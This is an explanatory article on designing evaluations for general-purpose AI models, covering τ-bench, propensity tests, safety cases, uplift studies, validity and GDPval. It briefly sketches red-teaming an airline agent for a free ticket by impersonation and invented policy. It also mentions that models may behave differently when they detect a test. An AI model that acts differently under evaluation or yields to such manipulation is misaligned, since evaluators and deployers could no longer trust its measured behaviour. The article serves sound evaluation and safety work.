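# Designing Evaluations for General-Purpose AI Models: Task Selection, Success Criteria and Benchmark Saturation

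## What an evaluation is made of

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test that supports a claim about what the model can do or tends to do. The tester gives the model tasks, grades the results and draws a conclusion from the grades. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, and people later find them useful for translation, programming, legal drafting and other work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that researchers cannot easily predict which of these jobs a new model will do well. Someone therefore has to test it. People use the results to decide whether a model suits a job, track how fast the field is moving and judge risk. Several developers have also promised to take certain precautions if a model does well enough on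 tests of dangerous abilities.

The meanings of "evaluation" and "benchmark" are not quite settled. In the glossary of *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, uses "evaluation" for one set of tasks. It notes that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The broader usage is more convenient, in which an evaluation is any structured test and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

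### One task, from request to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service work, and one of its airline tasks has all the usual parts of an evaluation. Mia Li, an invented customer, wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop, and she wants the lowest price if there is a choice. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She hopes to pay with two travel certificates, but if the airline takes only one, she will use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card.

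An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act over many steps, has to serve an airline customer called Mia. It gets the airline's policy document and thirteen tools, six of which change the database. A second language model plays Mia from a written instruction that the agent never sees. This setup and the criteria for success make up a task, which is a single test item. Yao and colleagues worded the instruction so that only one final state of the database is correct. If they had left out how Mia prefers to pay, two good agents could have made different bookings.

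A trial is one attempt at the task. Yao and colleagues print one trial in full, in which an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for Mia's user ID, looked up her profile and searched for direct flights. It found two, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., and Mia turned both down. The agent then found four one-stop routes, all through Atlanta. The cheapest cost $204 but left at 7 a.m. Two left late enough, at $255 and $261, and Mia chose the cheaper one. The agent explained that she could use only one certificate, waited for her to agree, and called the booking tool with $250 from the certificate, $5 from the card and three free bags, since she was a gold member.

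The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including every message, tool call and tool result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight booking. An agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

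A grader, which can be a program, another AI model or a person, scores the trial. For Mia's booking, it is a short program that compares the final database with the one the correct booking would have produced. An agent fails if it books the 204-dollar route, spends both certificates, charges Mia for her bags, or announces a booking it never made, even if the transcript reads like a pleasant and successful call. Some tasks in τ-bench also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as the size of a refund. For these tasks, the program scores the database and the facts separately as 0 or 1 and multiplies the two scores, so the trial passes only if both are right.

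Comparing databases takes little effort or judgment, but it can miss policy violations. An agent that booked the right flight without waiting for Mia's consent would break the airline's policy and still pass. Anthropic describes the opposite result on a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the policy that left the customer better off, but it failed the task as written.

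Evaluators usually run several trials of each task because a model's output varies from run to run. In τ-bench, the simulated customer varies too, because a model writes the customer's lines anew in each trial. In the 2024 runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o passed about 61 percent of single trials, yet its chance of passing the same task all eight times in eight trials was below 25 percent.

The model does none of this alone. The agent harness is the software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps: it passes messages along, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. So a score for "an agent" is a score for model and harness together. Yao and colleagues found that models did consistently better when they called tools through a built-in interface than when they had to write out their actions as formatted text. What the harness puts in front of the model matters as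 well. Without the policy document in its instructions, GPT-4o's success on the airline tasks fell from 33 to 11 percent, and it was the same model throughout. (An evaluation harness, confusingly, is something else: the software that runs all the tasks, keeps the transcripts, calls the graders and adds up the scores.)

A suite is a collection of tasks with a common aim. The airline suite has fifty tasks, and it can serve as a benchmark because the tasks and the scoring rule stay fixed. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on how agents should ask users for information, still used this design. It ran fifty airline tasks from τ²-bench with four simulated personalities each, for 200 trials per configuration. A trial passed only if the final database exactly matched the expected one.

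Evaluations of earlier language models usually consisted of one prompt, one response and a check on the response. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to computer science, and GPQA has science questions that non-experts answer badly even after half an hour of searching the web. Bercovich (2026) recalls in *Good Benchmarks* that evaluations of that period tested whether an AI understood something or could finish a small, well-defined job. Later evaluations gave agents longer tasks, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from its source code. But task length was still limited. METR, a non-profit evaluator, based its first estimates of how long a job AI can complete mostly on tasks that had taken human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A benchmark also becomes less useful once it is saturated,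 meaning that the best models score near its maximum and it no longer separates them.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Mia's booking is a capability test, which measures whether the model can do the job. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when it has more than one option. *A starter guide for Evals*, by the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research, describes the difference as "can" versus "wants to" (the quotation marks are in the original) and gives the example of a model that is able to create a new pandemic virus but would never do so in practice.

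*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". One successful trial does not show reliability, because it may be luck, and a failed one may only mean that the test did not get the model to make a proper attempt, for instance because it refused. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools or extra training.

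Propensities are systematic tendencies, such as a bias, a habit of flattery or a taste for risk. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that they need different mathematics. In the standard model from educational testing, the probability that a test-taker succeeds at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the probability is one half, and more ability always helps. With a propensity, too much can hurt as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

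P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. The factor A scales the peak to 1. If b₂ goes to infinity, the falling curve drops out and the ordinary capability formula is left.

One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. On average, these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless model chooses the third and an overcautious model chooses the first, though both may be able to calculate these averages.

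The researchers induced models from six families to lean one way or the other on four traits, including risk aversion. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted success better than either alone. Because the researchers had induced the tendencies, these results are better evidence for the measuring method than of how the models behave without intervention. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more traits and cites the European Union's code of practice for AI among the sources that recommend looking at propensities.

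The distinction changes what a tester has to do even when the task stays the same. Suppose an airline wants to know whether its agent tends to act without asking for the customer's consent. The database looks the same whether or not the agent asked, so the grader has to read the transcript. The tester also needs a rate over many conversations, preferably including some with impatient customers, since the agent may be more likely to skip the question with them.

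### Benchmarks and red-teaming

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks. In red-teaming, a tester looks for a particular behaviour, trying one input after another and adjusting to what the model does. A red-teamer working on the airline agent might take Mia's place and try to get a free ticket, first by pleading, then by posing as an employee, then by quoting a policy that does not exist.

Red-teaming and benchmarks support different claims. If a red-teamer's hundredth attempt produces a free ticket, the weakness exists, but the airline still doesn't know how often ordinary customers would run into it. A benchmark can measure that on a realistic set of conversations. If all hundred attempts fail, the red-teamer knows only that these hundred did not work. Red-teamers typically work by interacting with the model, but Apollo Research advises benchmark designers to do so as little as possible,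 because their tasks may otherwise end up fitted to one model's quirks. Designers find this advice hard to follow. Yao and colleagues repeatedly ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on their draft tasks to find ambiguous wording, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced some bias.

This distinction is independent of the one between capability and propensity. Red-teamers look for hidden abilities as well as bad habits, and a benchmark can measure either. Some evaluations are neither benchmarks nor red-teaming. CSET describes a RAND Corporation study that tested whether language models helped teams plan a biological attack. The study used up to 3,600 hours of participants' time and found that the models available then were not significantly more useful than the internet. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that automated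 benchmarks cannot meet every objective, though they are useful where time, money or expertise is short.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

An engineer who tests a program for reading handwritten postcodes knows what goes in, what should come out and what counts as an error. A general-purpose model has no specification that lists everything it should do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that these systems lack a specific objective and a bounded set of inputs, so evaluators test for broad properties like reasoning or linguistic understanding.

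Testers cannot try every possible task, because people can combine tasks at will. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. As systems become more general, the space of possible tasks grows from almost a single point to a vast space with many dimensions, and the number of tests needed for a given coverage rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. Testing every combination of ten levels per dimension takes a hundred tests for two dimensions and a hundred million for eight.

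Even one familiar task contains a lot of variation. Burden imagines that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could defeat a world champion and yet lose to an amateur. It would then be unclear whether Deep Blue is good at chess. This matters because testers want to predict how a system will do outside the test, and they normally assume that a system that can handle the hard cases can also handle the easy ones.

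Every set of tasks is therefore a sample that somebody chose, not a random one, since nobody has the full list to draw from. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the selection of tasks can substantially change how methods rank. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) had already objected to treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general progress. They questioned the benchmarks' construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

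Yao and colleagues chose shops and airlines for τ-bench partly because they could easily generate the data and write the rules from common sense, and they left medicine, tax and law for later. That was a sensible way to start. But it means that a high score is good evidence that a model can change a flight and weak evidence that it can file a tax return, and customers may well ask the same model to do both.

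## Deciding what the result should show

A company that uses a model to screen job applications may care most about not missing strong candidates or about keeping weak ones out. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives this example in its July 2026 guidance, which tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they pick a benchmark. The evaluator then works backwards from the decision, asking which claim would settle it, which ability or tendency the claim is about, what behaviour would reveal that ability or tendency, and which tasks require that behaviour.

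### From a decision to a task

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that it fears could substantially help a novice attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through this problem for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument has to hold up for longer if the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the developer cannot take them back.

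The claim "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" is too vague to test. Goemans and colleagues break it into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert finds and exploits software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They count the model's help as substantial if it makes the non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, who belongs to a higher tier of attacker. They start with the attacks that need the least skill, because a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That is plausible, but a model could be weak at easy things and strong at hard ones, like Burden's chess computer.

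The evaluation should measure how well the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, a 2024 guide from a company that builds tests for governments and AI developers, recommends concentrating on abilities whose absence holds an attacker back, that make up the hardest part of the work, or that let an attack grow in scale. The developer should look for successful break-ins on a practice system. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver exploits a flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. Irregular warns that many such exercises are closer to riddles than to real attacks, so the developer needs evidence, from experts or from trials with people, that success at them correlates with real skill.

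The last step in the design is to set a threshold, such as requiring that the model score no higher than cybersecurity apprentices do on the same tasks. Irregular wants thresholds that experts can mostly agree on when they see the results, and would much rather they disagree while the test is still being designed.

If the model beats the apprentices, the developer can no longer argue that it lacks the ability. But this doesn't show that a novice could use it, since a novice has to ask the right questions and notice wrong answers. If the model scores below the apprentices, the result supports release only as far as the tasks resemble real attacks and the testers brought out the model's full ability.

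### Two studies of novices

An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who don't. Two such studies in biology appeared in February 2026, and their results look contradictory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on computer-based problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

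In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was completing three tasks that model the core steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent).

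The models helped a great deal with problems on a screen, but Hong and colleagues found no significant help with completing the laboratory work. A developer who had only Zhang's result could conclude that novices with a model answer hard biology questions much better, but not that they can carry out the procedure. The laboratory result doesn't show that the models were useless, either. With only nine successes in all, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a much lower success rate or one more than twice as high. People with language models also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, again with a wide interval. The trial used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have overtaken.

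Both studies also had to decide who counts as a novice. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 84 percent of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience, but half studied biological sciences. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sets a floor and a ceiling on what a non-expert may know. These limits exclude people who know too little for any model to help them and people who know enough to need no help. Its researchers invited over 7,000 people, registered more than 2,000 and had 527 usable teams in the end.

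### Four purposes, four sets of tasks

Most evaluations are meant to help developers and buyers rank models, improve a product or check that an update hasn't broken anything, rather than to answer a question about attackers, and each purpose calls for different tasks.

| Purpose | Tasks it needs | Useful range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | The same tasks for every model, hard enough that some models fail where others succeed | Spread out, well below the maximum |
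| Guiding development | Things the system does badly now | Low at first, with room to rise |
| Catching regressions | Things the system already does reliably | Close to 100 percent |
| Ruling out a dangerous ability | Steps an attacker could not do without, no harder than in a real attack | Clearly below the threshold, despite strong elicitation |

Models have to be tested under equal conditions if the result is meant to rank them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends the same tasks, scoring and budget for all models, with one shared agent harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. However, a standard harness may lack something that a particular model needs, so a fair ranking can still understate what that model can do. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier material to keep the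 relevant parts available.

A team improving its own product can fit the tasks to that product. Anthropic describes how Descript tests whether its video-editing agent avoids breaking anything, does what the user asked and does it well. Such a team also needs to see where an attempt went wrong. Irregular suggests building checkpoints into longer tasks, so that a failed trial still shows how far the model got.

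Anthropic recommends that capability evaluations, the tests a team uses to improve an agent, start at a low pass rate. Regression tests check whether an agent can still do what it could do before, so it should pass them nearly 100 percent of the time. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks and an update lowers the agent's score by four points. If the agent normally passes 99 tasks, chance moves the score by about one point from run to run, so a fall to 95 stands out. If it has an even chance of passing each task, its score varies by about five points, and a four-point fall could easily be luck. But a suite on which the agent normally scores 99 is of little use for measuring improvement, because the score can rise by only one point however much better the agent becomes.

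Once an agent passes tasks consistently, they can "graduate", in Anthropic's word, to the regression suite. A saturated benchmark may therefore remain useful to a developer long after it can no longer rank the best models.

A rule-out evaluation is instead meant to show that a model can't do something dangerous. The reasoning is that a model capable of the real attack would pass the test tasks, so a model that fails them isn't capable of the attack. This holds only if the tasks are no harder than the attack, since a test that competent attackers fail would clear dangerous models too. But if the tasks are easier than the attack, a model may pass them and still be unable to carry it out. A pass therefore doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, only that the developer can't use this evaluation to rule out the danger.

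The second step holds only if the model made a proper attempt, with as much time and as many tools as an attacker would give it. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute on a simulated computer network. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. OpenAI recommends reporting such a score as a lower bound, which makes it a poor basis for ruling anything out.

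Goemans and colleagues write weak points like these into the safety case as "defeaters", reasons why the evidence may not support the claim. For very rare harms, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that even a perfect record over a feasible number of trials is uninformative, so the argument has to rest on other evidence. Once a model passes the tests, as newer models increasingly do, the developer must instead argue that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model reliably behaves well although it could cause it.

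### Construct, internal and external validity

The term "construct validity" comes from psychology, where a construct is a quantity that can't be measured directly, such as intelligence. Mathematical reasoning and hacking skill are also constructs. NIST warns that claims about a model often don't match what the benchmark measured. For example, a claim about mathematical reasoning may rest on a model's accuracy at answering maths problems, which could come from reasoning or from having seen similar problems.

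One way to check what a benchmark measures is to compare it with others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria that psychologists introduced in the 1950s. The first, convergent validity, is that tests of the same ability should agree, so models that do well on one set of maths problems should do well on others. The second, discriminant validity, is that these tests should agree more closely with each other than with tests of different abilities. If a maths benchmark tracked a history benchmark as closely as it tracked other maths benchmarks, it might be measuring general ability. Agreement alone is not enough, because ten benchmarks of hacking riddles could agree perfectly and still not predict whether a model could carry out a real attack.

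An evaluation has internal validity if the difference in results was caused by what the evaluator says caused it. Hong and colleagues assigned people at random, blocked language models in the internet group and had assessors judge the work without knowing who had used what. Four people in the internet group later reported occasional use of AI tools, but leaving them out changed no conclusion. Dropouts had a larger effect on the results. When the researchers counted everyone, the difference in the cell-culture task was not quite significant (68.8 against 55.3 percent), but among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions it was (79.7 against 62.5 percent). The comparison that includes everyone is safer because attendance came after the random assignment.

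External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging to keep participants from getting outside help, which makes the cause of any difference clearer. But a real novice could phone a friend with a biology degree, or keep trying for a year. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) describes the same conflict between control and realism in education research. A study in a real classroom is realistic, but pupils change classes or drop out, while a laboratory study can give convincing evidence that applies to very few situations. Language models add a further difficulty, because a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a test that are absent in ordinary use.

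### What 445 benchmarks report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark designers deal with construct validity. The researchers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model, which the researchers had checked against human judgments on 50 articles, cut them to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its designers claimed.

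Most articles (78.2 percent) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with terms like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half of the articles (53.4 percent) offered some evidence of construct validity, a generous count that includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared their benchmark with similar ones (35.2 percent), human performance (32.4 percent) or a more realistic setting (31.2 percent).

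These percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. And since the experts judged what the articles said, a benchmark may be valid even if its article never defends its validity. The review does establish that readers often cannot tell from an article whether its benchmark is valid.

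Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that many developers have used. Its makers wrote the problems from scratch and said what they were testing, both of which count in its favour. They also saw that arithmetic slips might obscure a model's reasoning, so they gave their model a calculator. But they did no error analysis, and models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the models had seen some of the old ones. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths. They are more cautious about treating the result as a measure of "logical reasoning", since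 the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two.

### What the official guidance settles

Several public and semi-public bodies have published guidance based on such advice. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is mainly for developers whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models fall under the strictest rules of the European Union's AI Act. It covers benchmarks and uplift studies, from design to documentation, and organises its advice around internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The EU's code of practice for these developers requires evaluations to demonstrate the same three qualities.

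The International Network wrote its 2026 document for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It starts with the purpose of the evaluation, then covers the construct to be measured and construct validity. Parts of its checklist match Bean and colleagues' almost word for word. It doesn't cover how to build new evaluations, test agents or propensities, or interpret results. A developer worried about novice attackers could use it to choose a question-and-answer benchmark, but for an uplift study it refers readers to RAND.

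NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US agency published in January 2026, also deals with automated benchmarks, but it includes the analysis and reporting of results. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft says evaluators should document what they want to measure and how they will use the result, state whether a benchmark measures this directly or is only a proxy for it, and claim no more than the test supports. In August, NIST followed with another draft, AI 200-2. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organisations a four-stage method for building assessments from their own objectives, so that they need not rely on a standard test.

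All of this guidance tells evaluators to plan for validity, and the Network and NIST both explicitly put the purpose first, then the construct, then the benchmark. They disagree more about scope, and critics want more from them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that benchmarks measure almost nothing but average accuracy. It reports tests of 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, which found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. It argues that an agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Because the same score can justify one decision and not the other, evaluators have good reason to name the decision first.

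The hardest choices still require judgment. The Network leaves open what an evaluator with little money should do first, and NIST asked commenters when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods. Irregular points out that a model that succeeds at 5 percent of the tasks may or may not be dangerous, depending on the threat. One success in twenty may be enough for an attacker who can retry freely, but of little use to one who gets a single attempt. Goemans and colleagues leave it to someone outside the safety case to set the acceptable level of risk and weigh the model's benefits. They express the limit in words because they don't think anyone can yet reliably check a model against a numerical one.

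## Choosing the tasks

An airline that wants to test its service agent can't try every request a customer might make, so it has to decide where to get the test requests. The sampling frame is the list that statisticians draw a sample from. If the airline uses last year's call records as its frame, it will miss customers who hung up while waiting and questions about routes that opened this year. The agent's score is then evidence about the calls on record, and the airline needs a further argument to extend it to other calls.

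### Where tasks come from

Records of real work are the most direct source of tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its own index of capabilities. These tasks are not artificial, but they come from one organisation, and some work leaves better records than other work. For example, a finished report is kept, but there is usually no record of the phone call that settled what it should cover. Logs of how people use AI have a different gap, because they mostly contain jobs that people already trust AI with.

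Experts can write tasks for which no record exists. But they tend to write what they find interesting, and may leave out an assumption that seems obvious to them. If the organisers ask for difficult tasks, an expert can submit a question about an obscure fact as easily as a hard problem.

Failures that users have run into are a good source of tasks for a team improving its own product. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, and looking for them in the bug tracker and the support queue. It warns that user feedback is sparse, comes from people who chose to complain, and leans towards severe problems. A suite built only from complaints will give a lower success rate than customers experience, because it leaves out the interactions that went well.

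Existing exams come with questions and official answers. *JFinBench* (2026) uses Japanese certification exams in finance, so each new sitting supplies new questions. Converting exams can introduce errors. In early versions, the software treated statements listed inside a question as answer options and copied "continued on the next page" into question texts, until human reviewers caught the errors. Exams also rely on assumptions about people that may not hold for models. For example, an examiner who asks for an inheritance tax calculation can assume that the candidate can read a client's letter and notice that a page is missing.

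Code repositories contain real problems and tests that show whether a solution works. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, takes reported problems from popular Python projects and runs each project's tests on the model's solution. This selection favours well-maintained public projects in one language, and faults that a test can detect. The solutions are often public, so models may have seen them in training.

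AI models can generate tasks cheaply and in any number, including rare combinations that no log contains. But if a model invents a hundred airline customers, many of them will probably resemble each other, state their wishes clearly and have problems with clear-cut solutions. If the same model then takes the test, it may also find its own phrasing unusually easy to follow. A tester can reduce these problems by having an ordinary program draw the flights, prices and payment methods at random, and by comparing the invented requests with real ones.

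### How GDPval chose its tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of paid work, covers 44 occupations whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector, they took up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They used GPT-4o to classify each occupation's tasks as digital or not, taking the tasks from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. An occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, after weighting by relevance, importance and frequency.

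The researchers then recruited people from these occupations who had at least four years of experience (the average was 14) and who passed a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Each expert wrote requests based on actual work, usually with reference files, and supplied the finished product, such as a presentation, a spreadsheet or a design drawing. The experts also matched their requests to the O\*NET task lists to show which parts of each occupation the requests covered. Every task went through at least three human reviews, and the average was five. The full set has 1,320 tasks (30 per occupation). OpenAI published 220 of them (five per occupation) as a "gold subset".

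Other experts in the same occupation graded the gold subset by comparing finished products without being told which came from a person and which from a model. The main score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the model's product at least as good as the human one. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Experts also have different tastes. Pairs of experts agreed on 71 percent of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with experts on 66 percent.

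In the 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 percent of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost and judged its product bad or catastrophic in about 29 percent of them, including about 3 percent that were catastrophic. In 23 percent of the losses, they thought GPT-5's product was the better one.

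Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what the models could save. On average, an expert took 404 minutes over a gold-subset task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But somebody has to check the model's work, which took 109 minutes on average, and redo it when it isn't good enough. GPT-5's win rate in this analysis was 39 percent, so the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

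The 90-fold advantage shrinks to 404/360, or about 1.12. This calculation still leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the checker overlooks.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI has published no comparable score for newer models. The news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that the September announcement of GPT-6 Astra didn't include one. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, dropped its own version of GDPval from its main index.

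GPT-5.5's score of 84.9 percent applies only to the tasks in GDPval, which cover part of the work in these occupations. GDPval leaves out manual work and digital work that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal data, specialised commercial software or talking to other people. The gold subset covers 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks that the researchers counted in O\*NET. The requests are also clearer than many real ones. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

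In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to the sampling frame itself. They think frontier AI will earn its first trillion dollars in a few fields where the best models are worth their price, so a test of those models should concentrate there. Their benchmark includes chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading, and omits government, real estate and insurance. Their follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), reports that the benchmark has 206 tasks from 14 specialised suppliers. The best model scored 12 percent at launch.

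The two benchmarks suit different questions, though Kan and colleagues call GDPval's choice a mistake. An economist who wants to know how much ordinary office work models can do has a reason to include estate agents, but an investor deciding whether the next model will justify its price may not. Neither set of tasks is much use for the other purpose, and comparing 84.9 percent with 12 percent would show only that the tasks and the scoring differ.

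### Selecting tasks that models fail

Unlike GDPval, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) accepted only questions that models had failed to answer. It has 2,500 short-answer and multiple-choice questions, written by specialists in a wide range of academic subjects. Before a question could go to reviewers, it was tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, along with two further models if it contained no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while at most one could get a multiple-choice question right, since a model might guess correctly. More than 70,000 submission attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and expert review reduced these to the final set.

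The filter left models plenty of room to improve on the exam at a time when the best ones were close to the maximum score on older tests. But it also changes what a score means. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 candidate questions. It always answers 600 correctly, gets 200 right half the time, and can't answer 170. It is marked wrong on the remaining 30 because their official answers are wrong. Its expected score on the whole pool is 70 percent.

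Now the organisers keep only the questions the model fails on one attempt. This removes the 600 and about 100 of those it gets right half the time. Of the 300 left, the model can expect to answer 50 on a second attempt, or 17 percent, even though it is exactly as good as before. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores on their exam, such as GPT-4o's score of about 3 percent, are partially by design.

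The same example shows how filtering raises the share of faulty questions. The pool contained 30 of them, or 3 percent, and all 30 survive the filter, so they make up 10 percent of the exam. A strong model is especially likely to fail a question whose official answer is wrong, so the filter keeps nearly all of these questions while removing most of the sound ones. Reviewers then have to find the faulty questions that remain.

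Filtering also distorts comparisons between models. A second model that also scored 70 percent on the pool, but whose mistakes on the sound questions were unrelated to the first model's, would answer about 72 percent of the 270 sound questions that survive. It would therefore score about 65 percent on the exam, compared with the first model's 17. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the actual distortion is smaller, and Phan and colleagues reduced it further by filtering with models from three developers. But a model used in the filtering is still at a disadvantage against a new one that wasn't.

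Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes. The researchers later estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4 percent of the public questions, and a review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the figure at about 18 percent. Disagreement does not prove that the official answer is wrong, since experts can be wrong too.

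Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more problems in a larger audit, *HLE-Verified*. They checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own specialists at Alibaba. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. One faulty question concerned a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. The two models in the question were identical, which makes the correct acceptance rate exactly 1. The official answer was slightly lower, so a model that understood the method would have been marked wrong. The question's writer had factored in the small numerical differences that different computing routines on a graphics chip can produce.

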